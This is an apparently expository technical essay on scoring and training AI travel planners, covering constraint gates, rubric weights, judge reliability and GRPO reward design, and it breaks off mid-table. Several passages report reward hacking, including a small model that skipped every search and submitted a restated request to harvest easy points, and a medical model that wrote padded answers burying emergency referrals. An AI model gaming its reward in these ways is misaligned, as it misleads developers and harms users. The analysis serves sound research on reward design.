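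*Behavior2Trip* shows how much pass rates can differ between requiring a plan to satisfy every constraint and using a more flexible language-model evaluation. On the hardest requests, the best planner satisfied every constraint in 5.0% of its plans, but the language-model evaluation passed 74.3%. The paper attributes the higher rates to the language model's tolerance for variation. The two rates don't show whether the rules rejected many good plans or the language model accepted many bad ones. The published pass rates also need some caution, because GPT-4.1 is listed as satisfying all constraints in 7.0% of medium-difficulty plans but all the commonsense constraints in only 3.0%, which is impossible.

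One way to keep most of the protection and lose less information is to give partial credit below the gate:

$$S = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the plan fails any required check} \\ 1 + q & \text{if it passes them all} \end{cases}$$

Plan A scores 1.43, Plan B scores 0.9, and the corrected Plan B scores 1.95. A plan that fails every check scores 0. Every infeasible plan scores below 1, so quality can't compensate for a failure, but infeasible plans can still be ranked against each other. Gerevini and Long's alternative to a weighted sum follows the same principle.

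Partial credit counts all failures equally, so a plan with one disastrous fault scores higher than a plan with two trivial ones. A wrongly rejected plan still scores below every feasible plan, although it keeps most of its first point.

Designers can reduce that damage by choosing carefully which checks go into the gate. A check for closed museums belongs there, because the database shows whether a museum is open and the traveller can't get into a closed one. The minimum length of a meal is a convention that many travellers would ignore, so it fits better among the soft scores. A plan with a 50-minute lunch would then lose a little of its quality score instead of all of it.

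## Where do the weights come from, and how much do they matter?

If a short lunch lowers a plan's quality score instead of failing the plan, somebody has to decide by how much. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of weights. A rubric's designers can set them by hand, or a program can fit them to people's choices, derive them from correlations between the criteria, or adjust them during training. But judges that use rubrics typically give each of $K$ criteria the same weight, $1/K$, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026).

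### Equal weights, unequal influence

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes two ways equal weights can favour the worse answer. Several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one, and an answer can get credit twice for the same thing when criteria overlap. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to leaving Tuesday free, using clear headings and having a friendly tone. A plan that fills Tuesday but meets the other two criteria scores 2/3, while a plan that meets only the Tuesday criterion scores 1/3.

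Even when all the criteria matter equally, the judge may not separate good plans from bad ones equally well on each. Fan and colleagues call this separation the *reward gain*:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{criterion } k \text{ satisfied}] - \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{criterion } k \text{ not satisfied}],$$

where $D_k$ is the judge's score on criterion $k$. The criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain, $w_k \Delta_k$. If the judge gives an average of 0.9 to plans that cover the landmarks and 0.1 to plans that don't, the gain is 0.8. If it gives 0.6 to varied plans and 0.4 to repetitive ones, the gain is 0.2, and landmarks count four times as much as variety at the same weight.

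Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores until every gain is 1 made the rankings worse, even when they used the true labels to get the rescaling exactly right. With Mistral-7B as the judge on one dataset, the share of groups in which every candidate was in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Part of the reason is that rescaling also magnifies random errors. In the example, the variety scores have to be multiplied by 5 and the landmark scores by only 1.25, so random errors about variety grow four times as much. A small gain often means that the judge is unsure, and then it may be better for the criterion to count for less. Fan and colleagues' own method limits how far any single criterion can push two candidates apart, and it ranked candidates better than the other methods they tested.

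### Letting someone choose

Weights chosen by hand are at least visible, so anyone who disagrees with them can change them and recalculate the scores. One benchmark, for example, gives a 60% weight to a simulated traveller's rating of the whole trip.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares using explicit weights with leaving the weighing to the judge. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion and a formula adds up the weighted results. In the implicit version, the judge reads all the criteria, labeled by importance, and returns one overall score. The implicit version avoids the need to tune weights, but nobody can see how much each criterion counted.

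Assigned weights can also be corrected using actual outcomes. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which scores the work of coding agents, starts with weights assigned by a "teacher" and warns that they can overemphasise secondary behaviour. It then searches for weights that rank pairs of past attempts in the same order as their actual outcomes. During the search, it also changes the judge's scores slightly so that the chosen weights don't depend on small judging errors.

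### Fitting weights to the experts' choices

Travel plans have no such outcomes on record, so the nearest substitute is people's opinions. How well weights can be fitted to those opinions depends on how people formed them. *Autorubric* includes a set of student answers that teaching assistants had marked against a rubric, without recording the points for each criterion. A regression recovered weights close to 1 or 2 points, and on three of the four questions it explained at least 98% of the variation in marks. It explained only 54% on the fourth, where graders had marked some answers as a whole and adjusted others by hand.

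The travel experts behind *TripScore* also judged whole itineraries. Qu and colleagues used their votes to fit 13 parameters: seven weights for the general quality measures, four for the preferences in form-like requests, and the multipliers $w_3$ and $w_4$ for the two groups. The search looks for the parameters $\theta$ that put the most pairs in the experts' order:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{sign}\big(R_\theta(p_1^{(i)}) - R_\theta(p_2^{(i)})\big) = y^{(i)}\big]$$

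Here $R_\theta$ is a plan's total reward, $p_1^{(i)}$ and $p_2^{(i)}$ are the two plans in pair $i$, and $y^{(i)}$ records which plan the experts preferred.

The method is a *grid search*, which tries combinations from a fixed list of values. Each quality weight can take five values, each preference weight three, $w_3$ three and $w_4$ seven. That makes

$$5^7 \times 3^4 \times 3 \times 7 = 132{,}890{,}625$$

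combinations, to be chosen using at most 1,468 pairs of plans. If the combinations were independent coin tosses, the luckiest would match the experts on about 57% of the pairs, not far below the 60.29% that the fitted score achieved on held-out pairs. The real danger is much smaller, because similar weights put most pairs in the same order, but it shows why agreement on the pairs used for fitting would be poor evidence.

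Qu and colleagues also report a result for a *Bradley-Terry model*, the standard way to turn choices between pairs into scores. Like *TripTailor*'s reward model, it turns the difference between two plans' scores into a probability. As *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets it out, a plan with score $s_i$ beats a plan with score $s_j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

If $s_i$ is a weighted sum of the plan's separate scores, fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Unlike the grid search, this takes into account how far ahead a plan is. A plan that leads by 0.01 has a 50.2% chance of winning and one that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, whereas the grid search gives both leads equal credit if the right plan is ahead.

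The Bradley-Terry model agreed with the experts on 58.20% of pairs. The fitted score is two percentage points better, but the width of the published interval suggests that the test used only about 210 pairs, in which case the difference is four or five pairs.

### What the fit can and can't establish

Several of the chosen values lie at the edge of the grid. Schedule density and location clustering have the highest available weight (0.7), and landmarks have the lowest (0.1). The multiplier $w_4$ is at the bottom of its range for form-like requests (0.1) and at the top for free-form ones (1.4). An optimum at the edge of a grid often means that a better value lies outside it. Qu and colleagues report that extending the range, for example down to 0.05, brought no statistically significant improvement on the validation pairs, but with so few pairs, only a fairly large improvement would have been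 significant.

Their strongest evidence against overfitting is *nested cross-validation*. They divided the pairs into five parts and tested on each part in turn, using only the other four to choose the weights. Agreement averaged 61.75%, with a standard deviation of 2.59 points between parts. Because the search never used the pairs it was tested on, a lucky search can't explain this result, and the score very probably captures something about the experts' preferences. The bootstrap interval supports the same conclusion, but it's too wide to show that these weights beat the Bradley-Terry model.

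The rescaling test is weaker than it looks. Qu and colleagues tried four settings of $(w_3, w_4)$, from (0.5, 0.05) to (2.0, 0.20), and found that agreement hardly changed. But $w_3$ is ten times $w_4$ in every setting. Both plans in each pair are feasible and start with the same 2 points, so the difference between them is

$$R_1 - R_2 = w_3(Q_1 - Q_2) + w_4(U_1 - U_2),$$

with $Q$ for general quality and $U$ for preferences, as before. Doubling both multipliers doubles this difference and can't change its sign. Rescaling the weights within each group so that they add up to 1 can't change it either, because the formula already divides by their sum.

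They also smoothed those weights, which does change their relative sizes. Across all the variants, agreement on the validation pairs stayed between 58.5% and 61.3%. That is a sign of robustness, but it also means the votes don't determine the weights very precisely.

The designers chose the penalties for infeasible plans, the largest numbers in the formula, rather than fitting them. The experts saw only plans that had passed both stages of the gate, so their votes contain no information about whether the penalty for a format failure should be 3 points or 1.

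### How much the judge counts

The fitted weights determine how much of the quality score depends on the judge. For the general measures they are:

| Measure | Scored by | Weight | Share of general quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule density | Rule | 0.7 | 25% |
| Location clustering | Rule | 0.7 | 25% |
| Hotel consistency | Rule | 0.5 | 18% |
| Use of daytime hours | Rule | 0.4 | 14% |
| No repeated attractions | Rule | 0.2 | 7% |
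| Variety | Judge | 0.2 | 7% |
| Landmarks | Judge | 0.1 | 4% |

The judge's two measures have 0.3 of the total weight of 2.8, or 10.7%. On form-like requests, rules score all the preferences, and general quality and preferences are worth up to 1.0 and 0.1 points. The judge's share of the quality range is therefore

$$\frac{0.107}{1.0 + 0.1} \approx 10\%.$$

On free-form requests, the judge's rating of how well the plan fulfils the request is worth up to 1.4 points, and the share becomes

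$$\frac{0.107 + 1.4}{1.0 + 1.4} \approx 63\%.$$

(It is 58% if one leaves out empty requests, because a plan for any other request gets at least 0.2 for fulfilment.)

On a form-like request, leaving out every famous sight lowers a four-day plan's score by 0.036 points, while having one day with less than four hours of activities lowers it by 0.0625. On a free-form request, one step on the judge's five-point fulfilment scale changes the score by 0.28 points, which is more than schedule density can change it across its entire range.

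Experts may still care about landmarks. The judge's ratings may be too noisy to predict their choices, or nearly all the plans may have included the main sights, in which case the votes couldn't show how much a missing one matters. The experts also wrote down the reasons for their choices, so counting how often they mentioned landmarks would be an easy check.

### Removing parts of the score

Qu and colleagues tested each component's effect by removing it and ranking the planners again. For each planner, they used only requests for which both that planner and GPT-5.4 had produced feasible plans, so failures at the gate couldn't affect the result. The table gives Kendall's tau between each new ranking and the one from the full score.

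| Version of the score | Form-like requests | Free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| Judge only | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Without schedule density | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Without variety | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Without the form-like preferences | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Without request fulfilment | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A tau of 0.85 means that about 92% of pairs of planners stay in the same order. At −0.07, slightly fewer than half do, so for free-form requests, the ranking from the rules alone is unrelated to the full ranking.

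A low correlation shows only that the total depends on the component removed, although Qu and colleagues take these results as evidence that evaluation needs both rules and a judge. Any component with enough weight and variation will have this effect. If the program replaced the fulfilment rating with a number based on the length of the planner's name, and kept the multiplier of 1.4, the full ranking would largely follow the names. Removing that component would then leave an unrelated ranking, as in the table. One could test whether the fulfilment rating is valid by removing it and checking whether agreement with the experts on free-form pairs falls.

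In the form-like column, preferences make up only 9% of the quality range, yet removing them changes the ranking far more than removing schedule density, which makes up 23%. This is probably because planners differ more on preferences. If two planners' average preference scores are 0.2 apart, the total changes by 0.02. If their schedule density scores are 0.02 apart, the total changes by 0.005, despite the larger weight. A weight matters only to the extent that the scores it multiplies differ, so Fan and colleagues' point about gains applies to planners as well as to criteria.

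### What moves the average

The choice of points for feasibility can matter more than any of the fitted weights. On form-like requests, GPT-5.4 averages 1.69 and Qwen3-14B, after reinforcement learning, averages 1.87. The smaller model seems to write better plans. The calculation that compared GPT-5.4 with DeepSeek-V3.2 gives a different picture, again assuming that plans which fail the gate earn no quality credit:

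| | GPT-5.4 | Trained Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the format checks (−3 points) | 18% | 15% |
| Fail only the commonsense checks (0 points) | 6% | 5% |
| Feasible | 76% | 80% |
| Average score of feasible plans | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Average score of all plans | 1.69 | 1.87 |

The trained model leads GPT-5.4 by 0.18 points. It gains about 0.09 from fewer format penalties and 0.13 from more feasible plans, and loses 0.04 on quality, where GPT-5.4's feasible plans are slightly better. If a feasible plan earned only its quality points and every other plan earned 0, the two models would be practically tied, at about 0.7 each.

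The 0.05 quality gap is uncertain because the two averages cover different requests. The trained model may have produced feasible plans for some harder requests where GPT-5.4 failed, and those plans could have lowered the trained model's average.

For free-form requests, Qu and colleagues directly compare the feasible plans of the trained model and GPT-5.4. The full scores are almost equal, at 2.42 for the trained model and 2.43 for GPT-5.4, and the trained model leads on the rule-only score, 1.91 to 1.88. These scores can't be on the scale of the reward formula. That formula gives every feasible plan 2 points before adding any quality, and the rule-only score is supposed to include feasibility, so no average could be below 2. Without knowing the scale, one can't tell whether a lead of 0.03 is large, or combine these figures with the averages above.

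### What a weighted sum assumes

Better weights can't fix a score whose parts shouldn't be added. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several qualities, have worked out when adding is legitimate. Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that with three or more qualities, a sum can represent a person's ranking of the options only if the qualities are *mutually preferentially independent*. This means the trade-offs a person would accept between some of the qualities don't depend on the levels of the others.

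Travel plans can easily violate this condition. A traveller might give up a free evening to see one more landmark if their hotel is in the centre, but might refuse if it is an hour away. The trade-off between free evenings and landmarks then depends on the hotel, so no fixed set of weights can describe it.

Even when the trade-offs are fixed, rating each attribute separately can cause errors. Smith and Dyer give the example of a person who values a life by multiplying its quality $q$ by the square root of its length $l$ in years (and by a term for consumption, held constant here). These preferences have an additive form, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. But an analyst who asks about quality and length separately will naturally get $q$ and $\sqrt{l}$, and adding those can put options in the wrong order.

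The person prefers 25 years at $q = 0.5$ to four years in perfect health ($q = 1$), by 2.5 to 2. If the analyst rescales health (from a range of 0.2 to 1) and length (from a range of 0 to 50 years) to run from 0 to 1, and averages them, the shorter life scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.54.

The condition that fails here is *difference independence*, which requires an improvement in one quality to be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Better health, for example, is worth more to someone who will live longer. Similarly, adding the castle to an itinerary is worth little if the schedule allows only 20 minutes there, but a judge that rates landmarks separately from pace gives it full credit. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises flat weighted sums for ignoring such dependencies, and adjusts each score according to related criteria before adding them up. Smith and Dyer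 suggest a simpler approach, which is to ask people whether their trade-offs, and the value they place on an improvement, depend on the other qualities.

Adding ratings also assumes that the steps on each scale are equal. In another of Smith and Dyer's examples, a doctor choosing where to work rates San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. Equal steps would give Boston 75 instead of 60 and Chicago 25 instead of 15. The order would be the same, but Boston's exaggerated score could change the doctor's choice once a score for salary was added.

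Each step up the fulfilment scale in *TripScore* adds the same 0.28 points. Going from 2 to 3 takes a plan from missing the user's main requirements to meeting most of them, while going from 4 to 5 mostly means polishing details. Most travellers would presumably care more about the step from 2 to 3.

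## What happens when a planner is trained on the combined score?

A score with uneven steps or the wrong weights can still rank finished plans fairly well. But when a developer uses it as a reward to train a planner, the planner tends to learn to write plans that exploit the score's errors.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of the models in this section learn through GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm for training language models on a reward. The planner writes a group of plans for the same request, eight in the experiments by Qu and colleagues and in *Planner-R1*. A program scores each plan, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For plan $i$ in a group of $G$, the result is its *advantage*:

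$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes the tokens of a plan with a positive advantage more likely and those of a plan with a negative advantage less likely. For each token, it tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated planner divided by its probability when the planner wrote the plan. The clip removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a factor of about $1 \pm \epsilon$ in one update.

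Every token in a plan gets the same advantage. If Plan B scores below its group's average because of the closed museum, the update discourages the castle and the harbour as well as the museum. If all eight plans get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from that request, however good or bad the plans are.

When the reward includes a large penalty, dividing by the standard deviation can shrink the differences between plans that avoid the penalty. Suppose a group in *TripScore* has six ordinary feasible plans that score 2.6, a better one that scores 2.8, and one that fails a format check and scores −3. The standard deviation is 1.86, so the better plan's lead of 0.2 points is only 0.11 standard deviations. If the eighth plan were another ordinary feasible one, the standard deviation would be 0.066 and the same lead would be 3.0 standard deviations.

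The table repeats the calculation for other rewards. The ordinary plans always have a quality score of 0.6, and the better plan has 0.8. The partial-credit and smooth-gate formulas come from the comparison of aggregation methods and are applied to an eighth plan that fails one of ten checks.

| Eighth plan | Its reward | Its advantage | Better plan's lead over the ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
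| Fails the format checks in *TripScore* | −3 | −2.64 | 0.11 |
| Fails a commonsense check in *TripScore* | 0 | −2.64 | 0.23 |
| Gets partial credit below the gate | 0.9 | −2.55 | 0.80 |
| Gets reduced credit from a smooth gate ($k = 20$) | 1.06 | −2.49 | 1.04 |
| Passes, with ordinary quality | 2.6 | −0.38 | 3.02 |

A larger penalty hardly discourages the failure any more strongly, because in a group of eight no advantage can fall below $-\sqrt{7}$, or −2.65. Its main effect here is to shrink the differences between the feasible plans. (The distinction between −3 and 0 does matter in a group with both kinds of failure.)

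A failure also changes which plans training makes more likely. The ordinary plans have an advantage of +0.36 when one plan in the group fails its format checks and −0.38 when none does. Training can therefore make a dull plan like Plan A more likely just because another plan in its group failed those checks.

This probably happens often. Before GRPO, the 14-billion-parameter planner that Qu and colleagues trained passed the format checks on 82.8% of form-like test requests. If its failures were independent, 78% of groups would contain at least one failure. Failures tend to cluster on difficult requests, which lowers that figure, but the extra randomness used in the training runs raises it.

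When all eight plans pass, the opposite problem occurs, and GRPO magnifies even trivial differences. On a form-like request, one step on the judge's variety scale changes the score by 0.018 points. If seven plans tie and the judge's random error raises the eighth plan by one step, that plan gets the same advantage as it would with a real lead of 0.2 points.

### Rewarding parts of a plan

The planner also learns nothing when every plan in a group fails and the reward is all or nothing. In *Planner-R1*, researchers at LinkedIn addressed this by giving partial credit for *TravelPlanner*'s constraints. Their reward is

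$$r = r_{\text{schema}} \big( \lambda_1 m_c + \lambda_2 m_u + \lambda_3 M_c + \lambda_4 M_u + \lambda_5 P \big).$$

Here $r_{\text{schema}}$ is 1 if the plan is in the required format and 0 otherwise. The terms $m_c$ and $m_u$ are the shares of commonsense constraints and user-stated requirements that the plan satisfies. $M_c$ is 1 if the plan satisfies all the commonsense constraints, $M_u$ is 1 if it satisfies all the user-stated requirements, and $P$ is 1 if it satisfies everything.

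The researchers compared three sets of weights. The dense reward sets all five weights to 1, the category-level reward keeps only the last three terms, and the pass-only reward keeps only $P$. A plan that passes seven of eight commonsense checks and meets every user-stated requirement scores 2.875 under the dense reward, 1 under the category-level reward and 0 under the pass-only reward. In a fourth setting, called a curriculum, training moved from the dense reward to the category-level reward, then to the pass-only reward.

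The experiments used two sizes of Qwen3, trained on 180 requests, with five runs of 500 steps for each setting. The table shows the average final pass rates on the test set, where the planner has to search for its own information. GPT-5 scored 21.2% without special training.

| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Category-level | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Pass-only | 0% | 44.3% |
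| Curriculum | 27.1% | 47.0% |

The small model needed the partial credit. Three of its five runs collapsed with the category-level reward, and all five collapsed with the pass-only reward. For the 32B model, the differences between rewards are within the noise.

The 8B model may never have started learning in the pass-only runs, so "collapse" may be the wrong word for them. It delivered no usable plans in the test before or after pass-only training. The untrained 32B model had a final pass rate of 0.6%. At that rate, about 5% of groups of eight would include a fully correct plan, or eight or nine of the 180 requests, which was apparently enough for the model to start learning.

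The category-level runs seem to have failed differently. Almost every plan was still readable, and on average 48.6% met all the user-stated requirements, slightly more than with the dense reward. But the share that passed all the commonsense checks averaged 30.2%, with a confidence interval of ±51.9 points. Two good runs and three that almost never passed the commonsense checks would fit these results. In those three, the planner had probably learned to earn a point by meeting only the user's requirements.

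With longer training on the dense reward, the 8B model reached 56.4% and the 32B model 56.9%. The 8B model needed less than a third of the computation to get to 90% of the larger model's peak.

*NATURAL PLAN*'s trip puzzles were not part of the training, so the models' scores on them give some idea of whether they had learned to plan more generally. The 32B model improved from 11.3% to 19.5% after 2,000 steps, while the 8B model fell from 12.9% to 10.7% after 3,000. Some of what the 8B model learned was therefore probably specific to *TravelPlanner*.

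### Do all the rewards have the same best policy?

The paper states that all these weightings "preserve the same optimal policy", meaning that the best planner is the same under each. This is true if some planner can satisfy every constraint on every request, because that planner earns the maximum under all three rewards and any planner that fails a request earns less.

A real planner can't do this, so training has to choose between imperfect ones. Suppose only two are within reach:

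- **Planner X** gets 40% of requests completely right. Its other plans are readable but satisfy only half of each group of constraints.
- **Planner Y** always passes every commonsense check and meets 80% of the user-stated requirements, but never all of them.

| Reward | Planner X | Planner Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Category-level | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Pass-only | 0.4 | 0 |

Y, which never produces a correct plan, scores higher than X under the dense reward but lower under the other two. A well-known theorem guarantees that bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, even for a limited planner, if they cancel out over the course of a task. The theorem does not cover the partial credit in *Planner-R1*, which is added at the end and never cancelled.

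The 32B results weakly suggest this effect. With the dense reward, 56.4% of plans met all the user-stated requirements and 42.3% passed everything, compared with 48.2% and 44.3% with the pass-only reward. The dense reward may therefore have produced more partial successes without producing more complete ones, but the confidence intervals overlap.

The dense reward can still be a reasonable choice, because a planner that never produces a correct plan can't learn from a pass-only reward. But developers should choose between trained planners by their final pass rate, even if they were trained on a different reward.

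### One answer for every request

Partial credit can also teach a model to earn only the easy points. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) studied how to train small models using records of a stronger model's actions. In early experiments on *TravelPlanner*, they used a staged reward that checked the hard constraints only after a plan satisfied all the easy ones.

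The reward rose steadily, so training seemed to be working. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the 4-billion-parameter model had settled on essentially the same response to every request. It immediately called the tool that submits the final planning request, without searching for anything. When asked to plan a week in Wisconsin on a budget of $5,700, the model listed in its reasoning the flight, hotel and restaurant searches it ought to make, then skipped them all and submitted a short request that restated the task. This ended the conversation and reliably earned the points for the easy constraints.

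A staged reward encourages this behaviour when the model almost never reaches the second stage. The hard constraints then create no score differences within a group, so GRPO can improve only the easy part of the score. Training does not reinforce searching for a hotel if searching rarely raises the score.

Penaloza and colleagues fixed the reward by linking each easy constraint to a related hard one. For example, once the model has booked a restaurant, the program can immediately check whether the restaurant meets the user's dietary needs. The model no longer has to satisfy every easy constraint before any hard one counts. In a separate customer-service test, they removed a tool that transferred the customer to a human, because the tool also kept leading to reward hacking.

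*TripScore* also uses a staged reward, and passing the format checks alone raises a plan's reward from −3 to 0. But Qu and colleagues began GRPO with a planner that already produced feasible plans for most requests, so it could usually earn the quality score.

### Collecting easy points in place of important ones

If a weighted sum lets high scores on minor criteria make up for a low score on an essential one, this compensation does more harm in training than in a ranking. A ranking may overrate the occasional plan that benefits, but training can teach a planner to neglect the essential criterion in every plan.

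The clearest demonstration is in medicine, where *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer health questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. The paper then compares two scores on the same benchmark questions. *Coverage* is the share of points the answer earns on a detailed rubric like the one used in training. *Appropriateness* uses separate criteria that doctors wrote, such as whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

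Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. The trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters in response to only "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which is that the referral should not be buried in a long text.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its main recommendation if it also named one more relevant item.

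They then retrained the model with different rewards:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold for credit | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
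| Rewritten groups with conditions that cancel their credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference, but changing the aggregation recovered a third to two-fifths of the loss. Requiring all the criteria in a group to hold acts as a small gate, since an extra detail earns no points if the group's main point is missing. The model can still add up points across groups, which may be why even the best version remains 17 points below the untrained model.

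A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. The effect also depends on the task. With the same kind of reward, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing.

*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a gate on the final answer helped when training models to answer questions whose evidence is scattered over very long documents. A correct answer earned 0.7 points, plus up to 0.3 for mentioning the people, places and other entities that link the evidence, and a wrong answer earned nothing. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.0 on five benchmarks with this gate, and 57.1 when wrong answers could also earn up to 0.3 points for entities.

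Even without the gate, a wrong answer earns at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7, so a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one. The harm probably comes from groups in which all eight answers are wrong. With the gate, all eight earn 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. Without it, GRPO gives the answer that mentions the most entities a large positive advantage, so the model can learn to list names.

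The ungated reward was still better than giving no entity points, which averaged 53.7. Partial credit for failures also helped the 8B travel planner in *Planner-R1*. The difference may be that a plan has to get something right to pass another commonsense check, whereas mentioning an entity requires no understanding. For travel, partial credit would then be safest on checks that compare the whole plan with a database, and riskiest when a judge is asked whether the plan mentions something.

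### When training pulls two judges apart

A judge that is right 60% of the time can compare planners over many requests if its errors don't depend on which planner wrote the plan. Training breaks that condition because the planner learns to write plans that the judge overrates.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to questions from a different benchmark.

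On medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8B model rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Leniency in the training judge would have raised its scores by a roughly constant amount, so it would not explain why one score fell while the other rose. The stronger judge could have made new errors as the answers changed, but the researchers also found that the model's outputs had become more uniform, which is consistent with the model relying on a few tricks.

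Their remedy, *rubric dropout*, leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards stay comparable, but a trick that satisfies one criterion is no longer rewarded every time. Over the last 200 steps, dropping about half the criteria raised the 8B model's average score with the stronger judge from 28.2 to 30.1 on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science.

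With dropout, scores still fell after the peak, but more slowly. The peak score on medicine hardly changed (31.5 with dropout, 31.2 without), so a developer who kept the model from step 240 would have done about as well there without dropout. Finding that step requires a second judge, though. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so they could afford it for periodic checks but not for every answer.

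### Normalising each reward separately

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object to adding up the rewards before GRPO standardises them. In their example, a model writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards of 1 point. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better answer then earns both rewards instead of one.

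GDPO standardises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

It then rescales the totals across the whole batch of requests, so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before this rescaling, totals of 0 and 1 in the example still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41.

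The improvements were fairly consistent. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Over five runs, the model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted answers with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation was not a safe alternative, because the model then never learned the format.

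In mathematics, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for keeping its response under 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to earn, and both algorithms maximised it within about 100 steps. This initially reduced correctness. Lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference.

It worked better to give the length reward only for correct answers. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the two changes gave these results:

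| | Length reward for any answer | Length reward only for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% | 53.3% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 57.7% |

Each change adds 3 to 5 points. The condition also let more responses exceed the limit, 12.3% instead of 0.2% with GDPO. The untrained model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time.

GDPO would give quality much more influence in the group with one unreadable plan. If feasibility and quality are separate rewards and the failed plan gets 0 for quality, the better plan's lead rises from 0.11 to 0.92 before the batch rescaling. The size of the format penalty no longer matters, because standardising a reward with only two values gives the same result whether the lower value is −3 or 0.

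Separate normalisation can also undo a gate. Suppose four of eight plans are infeasible and the program scores quality for all eight. One infeasible plan has a quality score of 0.8 and the other seven plans have 0.6. After normalisation, that infeasible plan's total is $-1 + 2.65 = 1.65$, while each feasible plan gets $1 - 0.38 = 0.62$, so a 0.2 lead in quality outweighs infeasibility. To prevent this, a developer who switches to GDPO has to apply the gate to the quality reward itself, withholding it from infeasible plans.

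In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, GDPO gives advantages of zero when the rewards have equal weights, although they write that the advantages would be non-zero. Three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so the model learns nothing under GRPO. It learns nothing under GDPO either, because the two sets of standardised scores are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights.

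More distinct advantages are not necessarily more accurate. After standardising, a reward that barely varies has as much influence as one that varies a lot, even if the small variation is mostly a judge's random error. Fan and colleagues' rescaled criteria had the same problem. Yang and colleagues point out that GDPO improves the resolution of the training signal but doesn't address reward hacking. If the judge overrates long answers, GDPO will be more efficient at teaching the planner to write them.

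### Is a judge needed in training?

Qu and colleagues trained with rules alone. They first trained Qwen3-14B to imitate 2,094 GPT-5.4 plans that had passed the format and commonsense checks. They then ran GRPO for one pass over the 3,493 form-like training requests. They also tried a simpler method, in which the imitation-trained model wrote five plans per request and was then trained on the best one.

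Three experts compared a plan by GPT-5.4 with one by each version of the smaller model and chose the better plan. The results include only requests where both plans were feasible and all three experts agreed.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Feasible plans, form-like | Feasible plans, free-form | Experts prefer GPT-5.4, form-like | Experts prefer GPT-5.4, free-form |
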